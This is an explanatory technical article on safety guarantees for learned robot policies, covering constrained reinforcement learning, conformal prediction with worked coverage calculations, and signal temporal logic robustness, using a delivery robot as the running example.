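# Conformal Prediction and Formal Specifications for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Robotics

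## Learned robot policies and the kinds of safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Roboticists have used it to make legged machines walk, mechanical hands turn objects and drones race. The learned policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with learned coefficients, and it comes with no proof that the robot will behave safely. Two tools from other fields can partly fill this gap. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating exactly what counts as safe behaviour over time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a finite set of test runs into a probability bound, without assuming a particular form of distribution for the data. Researchers combine the two to check trained policies, monitor them in operation, block unsafe actions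 and train better policies.

### The delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot might take a camera image and set its speed and steering ten times a second, making 600 decisions in a 60-second delivery. It must always stay at least 0.5 m from people, and it must reach a dock before the 60 seconds run out. The robot violates the distance requirement if it gets too close to a person at any moment, but whether it docked in time can only be judged over the whole delivery.

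The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Its state includes everything that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position, heading and speed, and the positions and velocities of the people nearby. The action is the speed and steering command. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state based only on the current state and action, and this independence from earlier history is the "Markov" property. A reward function assigns a number to each step, for instance a large one for docking. The robot doesn't have access to the state, only to an observation, in this case the camera image. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action from what it observes, and a rollout, or trajectory, is one complete run, recorded step by step. Two rollouts of the same policy will differ because the people move differently. The policy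 and its surroundings together determine a probability distribution over rollouts, so changing the policy changes the distribution.

Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of rewards along a rollout, usually with later rewards discounted. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, runs the current policy many times, mostly in simulation, while a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the future return from each state. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual measure of how well an action turned out, A = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. PPO raises the probability of actions with positive A, lowers that of the others, clips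 the objective to discourage large changes in a single update, and repeats the process. It doesn't need equations for how the robot or the people move, which is much of its appeal.

The simplest way to encourage safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot comes too close to someone, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 m. Plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but the right penalty weight varied widely between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

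### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety apart from the reward. Each step carries a separate cost, say 1 if the robot is within 0.5 m of a person and 0 otherwise, and the problem becomes

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E is the average over rollouts and d is a budget. Of the seven common constraint formulations that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this is one of the most popular, because cost has the same structure as reward and the same machinery works on both. Many algorithms simply maximise reward minus λ times cost, and raise λ for as long as the estimated average cost is over budget.

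A policy can keep its average cost within a limit and still be unsafe in some runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy has cost 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget. For the delivery robot, this would mean spending ten seconds within half a metre of somebody in one delivery out of ten, which is long enough for a collision.

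Even a perfectly optimised policy can meet a limit on expected damage while exceeding that limit in some runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) studies a toy problem in which the action "left" gives one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" ends the run. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the paper describes an optimal policy that goes left with probability c/(1+c) at each step. With c = 5, a sixth of the runs end with no damage and about 13 per cent with more than ten units. A policy that counts its moves and goes left exactly five times earns the same expected reward, with five units of damage in every run. Both policies meet the limit, so the constraint gives no reason to prefer the one with consistent damage.

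Measurements on larger problems are consistent with this. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with 100 runs for each trained policy and the same budget of 25. The worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only one result, from constrained policy optimisation, had a mean under budget. Its mean was 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139, and it made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9 where three of the other algorithms reached about 25. Each figure comes from one to four training runs. On two simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget with little loss of return.

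A much lower budget does control whole runs. The probability that a delivery contains any unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per delivery, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two kinds of constraint. If the robot averages at most 0.05 unsafe steps per delivery, then at least 95 per cent of deliveries contain none. The converse does not hold, because a robot can complete 99 out of 100 deliveries without an unsafe step and still exceed the budget. If it strays too close for 100 steps in the remaining delivery, it averages one unsafe step per delivery, which is 20 times the budget.

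Discounting makes matters worse, because violations late in a run count for little. Mestres and colleagues derive a correction factor, which is about 68 for 600 steps and a discount of 0.99. This turns the 5 per cent into a bound of 3.4, which excludes nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. A correspondingly tighter budget fixes this but requires more caution. They also found that training directly on the probability of a run without violations tended to stall, and went back to a cost per step. Their theorem bounds the constraint violation during training, but they report that their experiments did not meet its conditions on the number of rollouts and the size of the updates. Even a policy from a careful constrained method therefore needs a separate check.

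### Four kinds of guarantee

The guarantee we want determines what such a check should establish. Papers use "safe" for at least four guarantees that differ greatly in strength. Here is each one for the delivery robot, with a tolerated failure rate of 5 per cent.

| Kind | Statement for the delivery robot | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | In every delivery that the modelling assumptions allow, the robot stays at least 0.5 m from people at all 600 steps and docks in time | Anything outside the assumptions |
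| Probability over whole runs | With probability at least 95 per cent, a delivery has no step closer than 0.5 m and ends at the dock in time | One delivery in twenty goes wrong, perhaps badly |
| Probability at one step | At any given step, the robot is at least 0.5 m from people with probability at least 95 per cent | Every delivery has some unsafe steps |
| Average over time | Over long operation, at most 5 per cent of steps are closer than 0.5 m | One delivery is unsafe for half its length and the next nine are clean |

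If its assumptions hold in the real world, the worst-case guarantee implies the whole-run guarantee. A whole-run guarantee at 95 per cent implies the one-step guarantee at the same level, which in turn implies that the expected share of unsafe steps is at most 5 per cent. The reverse implications do not hold. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the whole-run requirement with safety averaged over the steps so that ordinary algorithms can handle it, and states that meeting the average is necessary but not sufficient for the whole-run requirement.

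A safety guarantee for each step can be much weaker than one for the whole run. If violations at different steps were independent, a robot with 95 per cent safety at each step would complete a clean 600-step delivery with probability 0.95⁶⁰⁰, about 4 in 100 trillion. The true figure would be far better because violations cluster: a robot that is too close now will usually still be too close a tenth of a second later. But the one-step guarantee alone does not determine that figure. A designer who knows nothing about the clustering and wants 95 per cent safety for the whole delivery has to demand a failure probability of 0.05/600, or one in 12,000, at every step. Even then, a guarantee about the distance to people at single steps does not cover whether the robot reaches the dock in time, which is a property of the whole run.

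Safety guarantees also differ in what their probabilities range over. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, the expected cost stays within a limit. This does not guarantee that most runs are safe.

### Why exhaustive verification is out of reach

Engineers can often get the worst-case guarantee for ordinary hardware and software. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as a method that explores every possible execution of a discrete model and ends with either a confirmation or a counterexample. For the delivery robot, the network, the physical world and the camera each make this approach unworkable.

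Verifying a neural network means showing that every input in some region gives an output in an allowed range. In a ReLU network, each unit passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and the check is easy, but n units have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding an input with a specified kind of output is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verification is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output number. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer all such questions in time polynomial in the size of the network.

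That result concerns the hardest cases, and verification programs settle many practical ones. They bound the network's output over a region of inputs and split the region into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. Teams compete at this every year, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organised the latest round, still call the problem open in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A robot policy is harder to verify because it runs in a loop. Each action changes the next input, so the looseness in the bounds accumulates over 600 steps.

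Following that loop also requires the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Ma and colleagues point out that verification methods typically assume the dynamics are known or deterministic. An engineer can measure the robot's motors and brakes, but nobody has an equation for where a pedestrian will step next. A bound wide enough to cover every possibility would include a person who lunges at the robot faster than it can back away, and no policy could keep the robot 0.5 m from that person.

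A camera also complicates verification. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the control loop as a composition of three maps. The camera maps the state to an image, the policy maps the image to an action, and the dynamics map the state and action to the next state. A verifier must analyse all three, but no equation gives the image from the state. The usual remedy is to train a neural network to generate images from states, then verify the system with this network in place of the camera.

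*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) shows how far this has got. Its test case is a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. The car's state is two numbers, distance and speed, and its images are 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. The paper divides the starting states into a 100 × 100 grid and decides all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and marking 3,464 as unsafe, which took 1,043 GPU-hours. In a colour version, 1,825 cells were still undecided after 550 GPU-hours. The delivery robot with one pedestrian needs eight numbers, for the robot's position, heading and speed and the pedestrian's position and velocity, so a grid at the same resolution would have 10¹⁶ cells. The proof also covers only the system with the stand-in, and no formal result links the stand-in to the real camera.

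The difference between the two can matter on public streets. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light and collided with a city bus. The driver braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the operator attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. A worst-case proof would have covered these conditions only if its camera model had included them.

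The alternative is statistical verification. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with exhaustive verification because it covers a chosen fraction of the system's behaviours, such as 95 per cent, instead of all of them. It can work from recorded runs, without equations for the pedestrian or the camera, and the guarantee it can give for the delivery robot applies to whole runs. This leaves three questions. The first is how a finite sample, perhaps a few hundred deliveries, can yield a bound on the next delivery that holds for any underlying distribution. The second is how to turn "stay away from people and dock in time" into a formula that a computer can evaluate on a recorded run. The third is how engineers can make a robot satisfy that formula, for instance with a shield that overrides dangerous actions, when the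 formula uses distances in metres and the robot has only images.

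## What coverage means and how conformal prediction secures it

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first form of conformal prediction in 1998. It retrains the predictor for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a neural network. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed split conformal prediction, which trains the predictor only once. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as the most widely used form.

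### The split conformal procedure

Suppose the delivery robot has a network that predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. Its engineers want a radius C such that the pedestrian ends up within C metres of the predicted spot with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ, the miscoverage level, is the permitted probability of a miss.

1. Collect K calibration examples that played no part in training, here one pedestrian from each of K separate deliveries.
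2. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that is larger when the prediction was worse. Here it is the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let C be the one in position p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If p is larger than K, set C to infinity.
4. For each new pedestrian, draw a circle of radius C around the predicted position. This circle is the prediction set.

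For example, 19 deliveries might give these errors in metres:

0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.55, 0.83

For δ = 0.2 the position is ⌈20 × 0.8⌉ = 16, so the radius is the 16th score, 0.36 m. For δ = 0.1 it is the 18th score, 0.55 m, and for δ = 0.05 it is the 19th and largest, 0.83 m. For δ = 0.01 the position is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the radius is infinite. The circle is then certain to contain the pedestrian, but the robot can't use it to steer.

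The guarantee holds whatever score the engineers choose, but the size of the prediction set depends on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the score were random noise, the sets would still contain the truth often enough, though they would be too large to be useful. Lindemann and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing a good score.

### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes only that the K calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, from smallest to largest.

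Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and let r be the new score's rank among all K + 1. Exactly r − 1 calibration scores lie below it. If r ≤ p, fewer than p calibration scores lie below the new score, so C, the p-th smallest of them, lies above it and the circle contains the pedestrian. If r > p, at least p calibration scores lie below the new score. C is one of these, so the circle misses. The circle therefore contains the pedestrian exactly when r ≤ p, and since every rank is equally likely,

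P(new score ≤ C) = p/(K+1) = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉/(K+1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so the probability is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K+1). With 19 deliveries and δ = 0.05, the probability is exactly 19/20. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound can fail. For instance, if every error were exactly 0.3 m, the circle's coverage would be 100%.

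This argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy or the distribution of its errors. A poor network makes large errors on the calibration data, so its circle is large. The argument does require exchangeability, however. Scores from the training examples would violate it, because the network was fitted to those examples and its errors on them are unusually small. Successive moments of a single walk aren't exchangeable either. Changing the robot's policy can also break the assumption, because people react to how the robot drives.

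The formula also gives the smallest usable sample. C is finite when (K+1)(1−δ) ≤ K, which rearranges to

K ≥ (1−δ)/δ.

The minimum is 19 calibration runs for a 5 per cent miscoverage level, 99 for 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. With the minimum number of runs, C is the largest calibration error, so one unusual pedestrian can determine its value. If the largest error in the list had been 2 m, the radius at δ = 0.05 would also have been 2 m.

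### How far to trust one calibration

The 95 per cent in the proof is marginal coverage, an average over both the calibration runs the engineers might have collected and the pedestrians the robot might meet next. But engineers calibrate once and then use the same radius for thousands of deliveries. They would rather know the calibration-conditional coverage, which is the share of future pedestrians that radius will cover.

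This share is random, and its distribution is known exactly when the scores are independent and continuous. For each of the K scores, the fraction of all possible scores that lie below it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of C is the p-th smallest of these K fractions, so it has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters p and K + 1 − p.

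With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, this gives Beta(96, 5), which has a mean of 95.05 per cent and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. About 44 per cent of calibration sets give a radius that covers fewer than 95 per cent of future pedestrians, and 2.4 per cent give one that covers fewer than 90 per cent. With only 19 runs, the chance of falling below 90 per cent is 13.5 per cent. With 1,000 runs, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, the standard deviation drops to 0.7 points. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often engineers get a calibration set that gives too little coverage.

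To guard against bad luck, the engineers can ask for a stronger statement with two probabilities: with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration data, the coverage is at least 1 − δ. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that the same procedure achieves this if it aims a little higher. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its expected value, one replaces the level 1 − δ by

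1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

For K = 1,000 and δ = β = 0.05, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, which makes C the 990th smallest score instead of the 951st.

Hoeffding's inequality is crude here. Vovk also gives an exact version based on the binomial distribution, which shows that the 962nd score is enough. The difference is larger for small samples, and the Hoeffding correction needs about 640 runs to give a finite radius, whereas the exact calculation needs 59. The largest of K scores covers less than 95 per cent of cases only if all K scores fall below the 95th percentile. This has probability 0.95ᴷ, which first drops below 0.05 at K = 59. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence in a particular radius therefore needs about three times the minimum sample for the marginal guarantee.

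The stronger statement also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the calibration runs must be independent draws from one distribution, and that exchangeability is not enough. Suppose only 20 recordings exist, and the engineers calibrate on 19 picked at random and test on the remaining one. The scores are exchangeable, so coverage is 95 per cent on average over the picks. But once the 19 are known, the test recording is known too, so coverage given those 19 is either 100 per cent or zero, depending on whether the radius covers it.

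Lindemann and colleagues test the marginal guarantee on a simulated robot that must visit two targets, whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. It has to be within 0.6 units of one target at time 5 and of the other at time 15, with 95 per cent probability. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, so a single threshold C bounds both. The planner then chooses a path that passes within 0.6 − C of each sensed position, which keeps the robot within 0.6 of the true position if the sensor error is at most C.

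They repeated the calibration and the test 500 times for each of three sample sizes. The sensor errors stayed within C in 96.3 per cent of trials with K = 100, 94.7 per cent with K = 500 and 95.7 per cent with K = 1,000. A percentage estimated from 500 trials has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the 94.7 per cent isn't evidence of a failure. In theory, coverage is within 0.05 percentage points of 95 per cent at all three sample sizes, so it shouldn't rise with K.

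They also checked individual thresholds, each on 500 fresh cases. The measured coverage should vary more than the Beta distribution predicts, because 500 cases give only a rough estimate of each threshold's coverage. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the combined distribution, called the Beta-binomial. For K = 1,000, the extra noise raises the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

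### Easy runs and hard runs

Suppose nine deliveries in ten are easy, with dry weather and few people, and the tenth is hard, with rain or a crowd. The circle contains the pedestrian in 99 per cent of easy deliveries and 60 per cent of hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 95.1 per cent, so the marginal guarantee holds. The calibration-conditional guarantee can hold too, and more data would only make the estimate of overall coverage more precise. But a pedestrian who meets the robot on a hard delivery still has a 40 per cent chance of being outside the circle.

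The person in the rain wants input-conditional coverage, which means coverage of at least 95 per cent in each situation the robot can observe. No method can usefully provide this for every possible distribution. Vovk proves a version of this result, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that also applies to the robot.

Suppose a method had this property. Let x be any exact camera scene and y any position, however implausible, such as 50 m down the road. Now alter the world so that, with a tiny probability ε, the scene is exactly x and the pedestrian ends up at y. In the altered world, a pedestrian seen in scene x does end up at y, so the method must include y in its prediction set for x at least 95 per cent of the time. But the probability that K calibration examples contain this event is at most Kε, which we can make as small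 as we like. The calibration data therefore look the same in both worlds, so the method must include y at least 95 per cent of the time in the original world too. Since y was arbitrary, this holds for every position, and the set has infinite expected size. The proof assumes that any exact scene has probability zero, which is reasonable for camera images or measured distances.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a weaker guarantee of 95 per cent coverage within every group of situations that makes up at least a tenth of the total. A simple way to get it is to demand 99.5 per cent marginal coverage. Misses then make up at most 0.5 per cent of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group of a tenth, that group has a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. For the robot, this needs at least 199 calibration runs and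 usually a much wider circle. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better in the expected size of its sets.

Engineers can still get coverage for groups they name in advance. If the robot can distinguish rain from dry weather, they can calibrate a separate radius for each, and the rank argument applies within each group. Each group then needs its own 19 runs. If one delivery in ten is hard, collecting 19 hard ones takes about 190 deliveries. This method doesn't guarantee coverage within a kind of difficulty that the engineers didn't list.

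Even for unnamed groups, the average miss rate limits how many situations can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality to the miss rate of each situation. If the average miss rate is at most δ, then for any fraction s, at least 1 − s of situations have coverage of at least 1 − δ/s. With δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, at least 90 per cent of situations have coverage of at least 50 per cent, and the robot above satisfies this bound. But at s = 0.05 the bound is zero, and a 95 per cent guarantee is compatible with one delivery in twenty taking place in conditions where the prediction always misses.

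Colombo also derives a bound that uses the variance of coverage across situations. With the robot's variance of 0.0137, the bound guarantees at least 60 per cent coverage in at least 90 per cent of situations, which is as tight as it could be. The variance is hard to find because it requires estimating coverage in each situation. Colombo's theorem for estimated variances assumes a known limit on the estimation error, which the calibration data alone cannot provide.

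Engineers try to make the prediction set larger where prediction is harder. In conformalized quantile regression, the network outputs a low and a high estimate instead of a single value. It might predict that a pedestrian on an empty pavement will walk 1.2 to 1.5 m in the next second, and one near a bus stop 0.2 to 1.8 m. The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside this interval, and is negative if the value falls inside. A threshold of C = 0.1 widens both intervals by 0.1 m at each end, and a negative C would narrow them. The guarantee is still only marginal, but coverage should be more even across situations if the network has learned which ones are uncertain.

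Colombo's measurements suggest that one shouldn't count on this. On a data set of aerofoil noise, conformalized quantile regression had a coverage variance of 0.015, against 0.013 for the plain method, and its intervals were about 50% wider. On a data set of crime rates, its coverage variance was slightly lower than the plain method's, at 0.007 against 0.009. Both differences are small compared with the variation between random splits of the data.

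### Covering a whole trajectory

So far each delivery has supplied one prediction, but the robot makes one at each of its 600 steps, and a guarantee for the whole run requires all 600 to stay within their circles. Although the errors within a delivery depend on each other, the deliveries can still be exchangeable, so the calibration data should consist of complete trajectories.

The obvious approach is to calibrate each step separately and divide δ among the 600 steps. With δ = 0.05, each step's share is the one in 12,000 worked out earlier, so the minimum-sample formula requires 11,999 deliveries. At one delivery every ten minutes, collecting them would take nearly three months of driving around the clock.

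Giving each trajectory a single score, its largest error over all 600 steps, solves this problem. If the largest error is at most C, so is every other error. The rank argument then applies to whole trajectories without dividing δ, and 19 deliveries are enough. However, the same radius must be used at every step. This works well enough when every prediction is for one second ahead, but a planner often needs predictions of a pedestrian's position at many future times, and predictions get worse further into the future. The largest error then almost always comes from the furthest prediction, so the circles for the near future are much too wide.

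Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, solve this by weighting the time steps. Their score is

R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the error t steps ahead and w_t is a positive weight. If R ≤ C, then R_t ≤ C/w_t for every t, so each step has its own radius. With C = 0.03, for instance, a weight of 0.15 on the next step gives a radius of 0.2 m, and a weight of 0.02 on the last step gives 1.5 m.

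To choose the weights, they split the calibration data in two. They use the first part to find the weights that minimise the (1 − δ)-quantile of R. The weights must add up to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would make every score zero. This is a hard optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, but they prove that a simpler version without those variables has the same optimal value. They then compute C from the second part. The split is necessary because the weights were chosen to make the scores on the first part low, so those scores are lower than a new trajectory's would be.

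They compared the method with dividing δ among the steps, using 100 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 95 per cent. For simulated pedestrians predicted up to 2.5 seconds ahead in 20 steps, the weighted score covered 95.6 per cent of whole trajectories, while dividing δ covered 99.5 per cent. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter over 25 steps, the weighted score covered 95.3 per cent and dividing δ covered 99.3 per cent. The excess coverage suggests that dividing δ makes the regions larger than necessary. The weighted regions were smaller in both cases. The difference was greater for the pedestrians because their prediction errors were occasionally very large, and dividing δ pushes the threshold far into the range of those rare errors.

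Splitting the calibration data between the weights and C involves a trade-off. In the F-16 experiment, using 400 of the 1,000 calibration trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller. But it left fewer trajectories for computing C, and the standard deviation of the coverage rose from about 0.77 to 0.95 points.

### Other bounds from the same data

Conformal prediction is one of several ways to get a guarantee from samples without assuming a form for the distribution. It takes a required reliability and finds an error limit that meets it. If the engineers already have a fixed limit, they can instead estimate its reliability by counting how often errors stay below it. Suppose prediction errors stay below 0.8 m in 980 of 1,000 independent deliveries. Hoeffding's inequality allows the engineers to subtract 3.9 percentage points from the observed 98 per cent and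 conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that errors will stay below 0.8 m in at least 94.1 per cent of future deliveries. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a tighter bound.

The conformal argument requires engineers to fix δ before anyone looks at the calibration scores. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) works out how much weaker the bound becomes if they choose δ afterwards to match the number of violations, since it must then hold for every possible number at once. On a simulated oscillator with 1,500 test runs, counting violations bounded the failure probability at 2.26 per cent on average, compared with 2.80 per cent for the conformal method. With 15,000 runs, the figures were 0.73 and 0.84 per cent.

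Scenario optimisation comes from control theory and is a closer relative. An engineer chooses some design variables, such as the gains of a controller, to minimise a cost while satisfying one constraint for each recorded run. The engineer may discard a few runs whose constraints are especially expensive. For convex problems, under some technical conditions, the expected probability that a new run violates its constraint is at most

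(r + d)/(K + 1),

where d is the number of design variables and r the number of discarded runs.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that choosing a conformal threshold is a scenario problem with one variable. The problem is to find the smallest C that is at least as large as every score left after discarding the r largest. With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, conformal prediction takes the 96th smallest score, discarding four. The scenario formula then gives 5/101, the same miss rate as the rank argument, and the scenario theory also reproduces the Beta distribution. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the analogy to controller design and interprets the discarded runs as the exceptions that a conformal guarantee permits.

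Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction differ when there is a design to choose. Scenario optimisation uses the same runs to choose the design and to certify it, but its bound grows with the number of variables. With ten variables and no discarded runs, a 5 per cent bound takes 199 runs instead of 19. The conformal guarantee doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has, but it needs fresh data after the design is finished.

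Researchers disagree about whether conformal prediction needs less data than scenario optimisation. Lindemann and colleagues cite experiments in which a conformal approach to optimisation under uncertainty needed less. Dietrich and colleagues conclude the opposite for two-probability guarantees, and recommend counting or scenario optimisation. In one of their comparisons, conformal prediction used 72,347 samples for a 5 per cent miscoverage level with β = 10⁻⁹, mostly because they required the realised coverage to be within half a percentage point of 95 per cent. For coverage of at least 95 per cent at the same confidence, the largest of 405 scores is enough, since 0.95⁴⁰⁵ is less than 10⁻⁹. The resulting set would probably be larger than necessary, and more data would shrink it.

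PAC-Bayes theory deals with training. It bounds the average error of networks drawn from a probability distribution, rather than the error of a single network. The engineers must choose a prior distribution before seeing the data, and the bound gets worse the further training moves away from that prior. But they can use the bound as the training objective and certify the result on the same data they trained on. For a large network, the bound can easily be too loose to be useful unless the prior was already close to a good solution. A conformal threshold works with the trained network as it is, and requires only some runs that were not used to train it.

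## Temporal-logic specifications and how satisfaction is measured

Conformal prediction needs one number for each run, but the delivery robot's requirement is still an English sentence. We can write the requirement in temporal logic as a formula that a program can evaluate on a recorded run, first as true or false and then as a number.

### From steps to seconds and metres

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) for computer programs in 1977. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the robot is at the dock". The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and four operators add time:

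- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.

"Stay off the crossing until the light is green" becomes ¬crossing U green, which also requires the light to turn green at some point. The operators can be nested, and their order matters. G F dock means the robot keeps returning to the dock forever, while F G dock means it eventually stays there for good.

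LTL has no seconds or metres. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković added both in 2004 with signal temporal logic (STL). Its smallest statements are predicates, which compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. The delivery robot's requirement becomes

G[0,60](distance to person ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,60](distance to dock ≤ 0.2).

The formula requires that the nearest person be at least 0.5 m away throughout the first 60 seconds and that the robot be within 0.2 m of the dock at some moment in that period. It assumes both distances are known, although a robot with only a camera has to estimate them.

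In a nested formula, the inner interval starts at each moment covered by the outer one. For example, G[0,50](stopped → F[0,10] moving) means that if the robot is stopped at any moment in the first 50 seconds, it must be moving at some point within the next 10 seconds. Checking this formula requires 60 seconds of recording, the sum of the 50-second and 10-second intervals.

### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict treats a run that passes someone at 0.51 m the same as one that passes at 5 m. Robustness, usually written ρ, is a number that tells them apart. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. A value of exactly zero is a borderline case. The rules build it up from the predicates:

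| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ c | distance at t, minus c |
| distance ≤ c | c, minus distance at t |
| ¬φ | −1 times the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ from t+a to t+b |

"Until" combines these rules. Each moment at which ψ might become true gets a score, which is the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value up to then. The value of "φ until ψ" is the highest of these scores.

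Here is a delivery recorded at six moments:

| Time (s) | Distance to person (m) | Minus 0.5 | Distance to dock (m) | 0.2 minus it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 20.0 | −19.8 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 15.5 | −15.3 |
| 24 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.0 | −10.8 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.2 | −6.0 |
| 48 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value of the "always" part is the smallest number in the third column, 0.2. The value of the "eventually" part is the largest number in the last column, 0.1. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so ρ = 0.1 and the run satisfies the formula. If the person had been 0.4 m away at 24 seconds, the value of the "always" part would have been −0.1, and so would ρ.

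The value 0.1 also means that measurement errors below 0.1 m cannot turn this run into a violation, because if every distance changes by at most ε, every minimum and maximum also changes by at most ε. The same margin can account for changes in distance between recorded steps. If the robot records ten times a second and its distance to a person changes by no more than 2 m/s, the distance can dip at most 0.1 m below the lower of two neighbouring readings. Six readings 12 seconds apart are far too sparse for this argument.

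### What a single number hides

The minimum over time depends only on the worst instant. The "always" part has the same value, −0.2, whether the robot passes someone at 0.3 m for a tenth of a second or follows someone at 0.3 m for the whole minute. The time weights used earlier for prediction errors don't help much here, because nobody knows in advance when the robot will come closest to a person.

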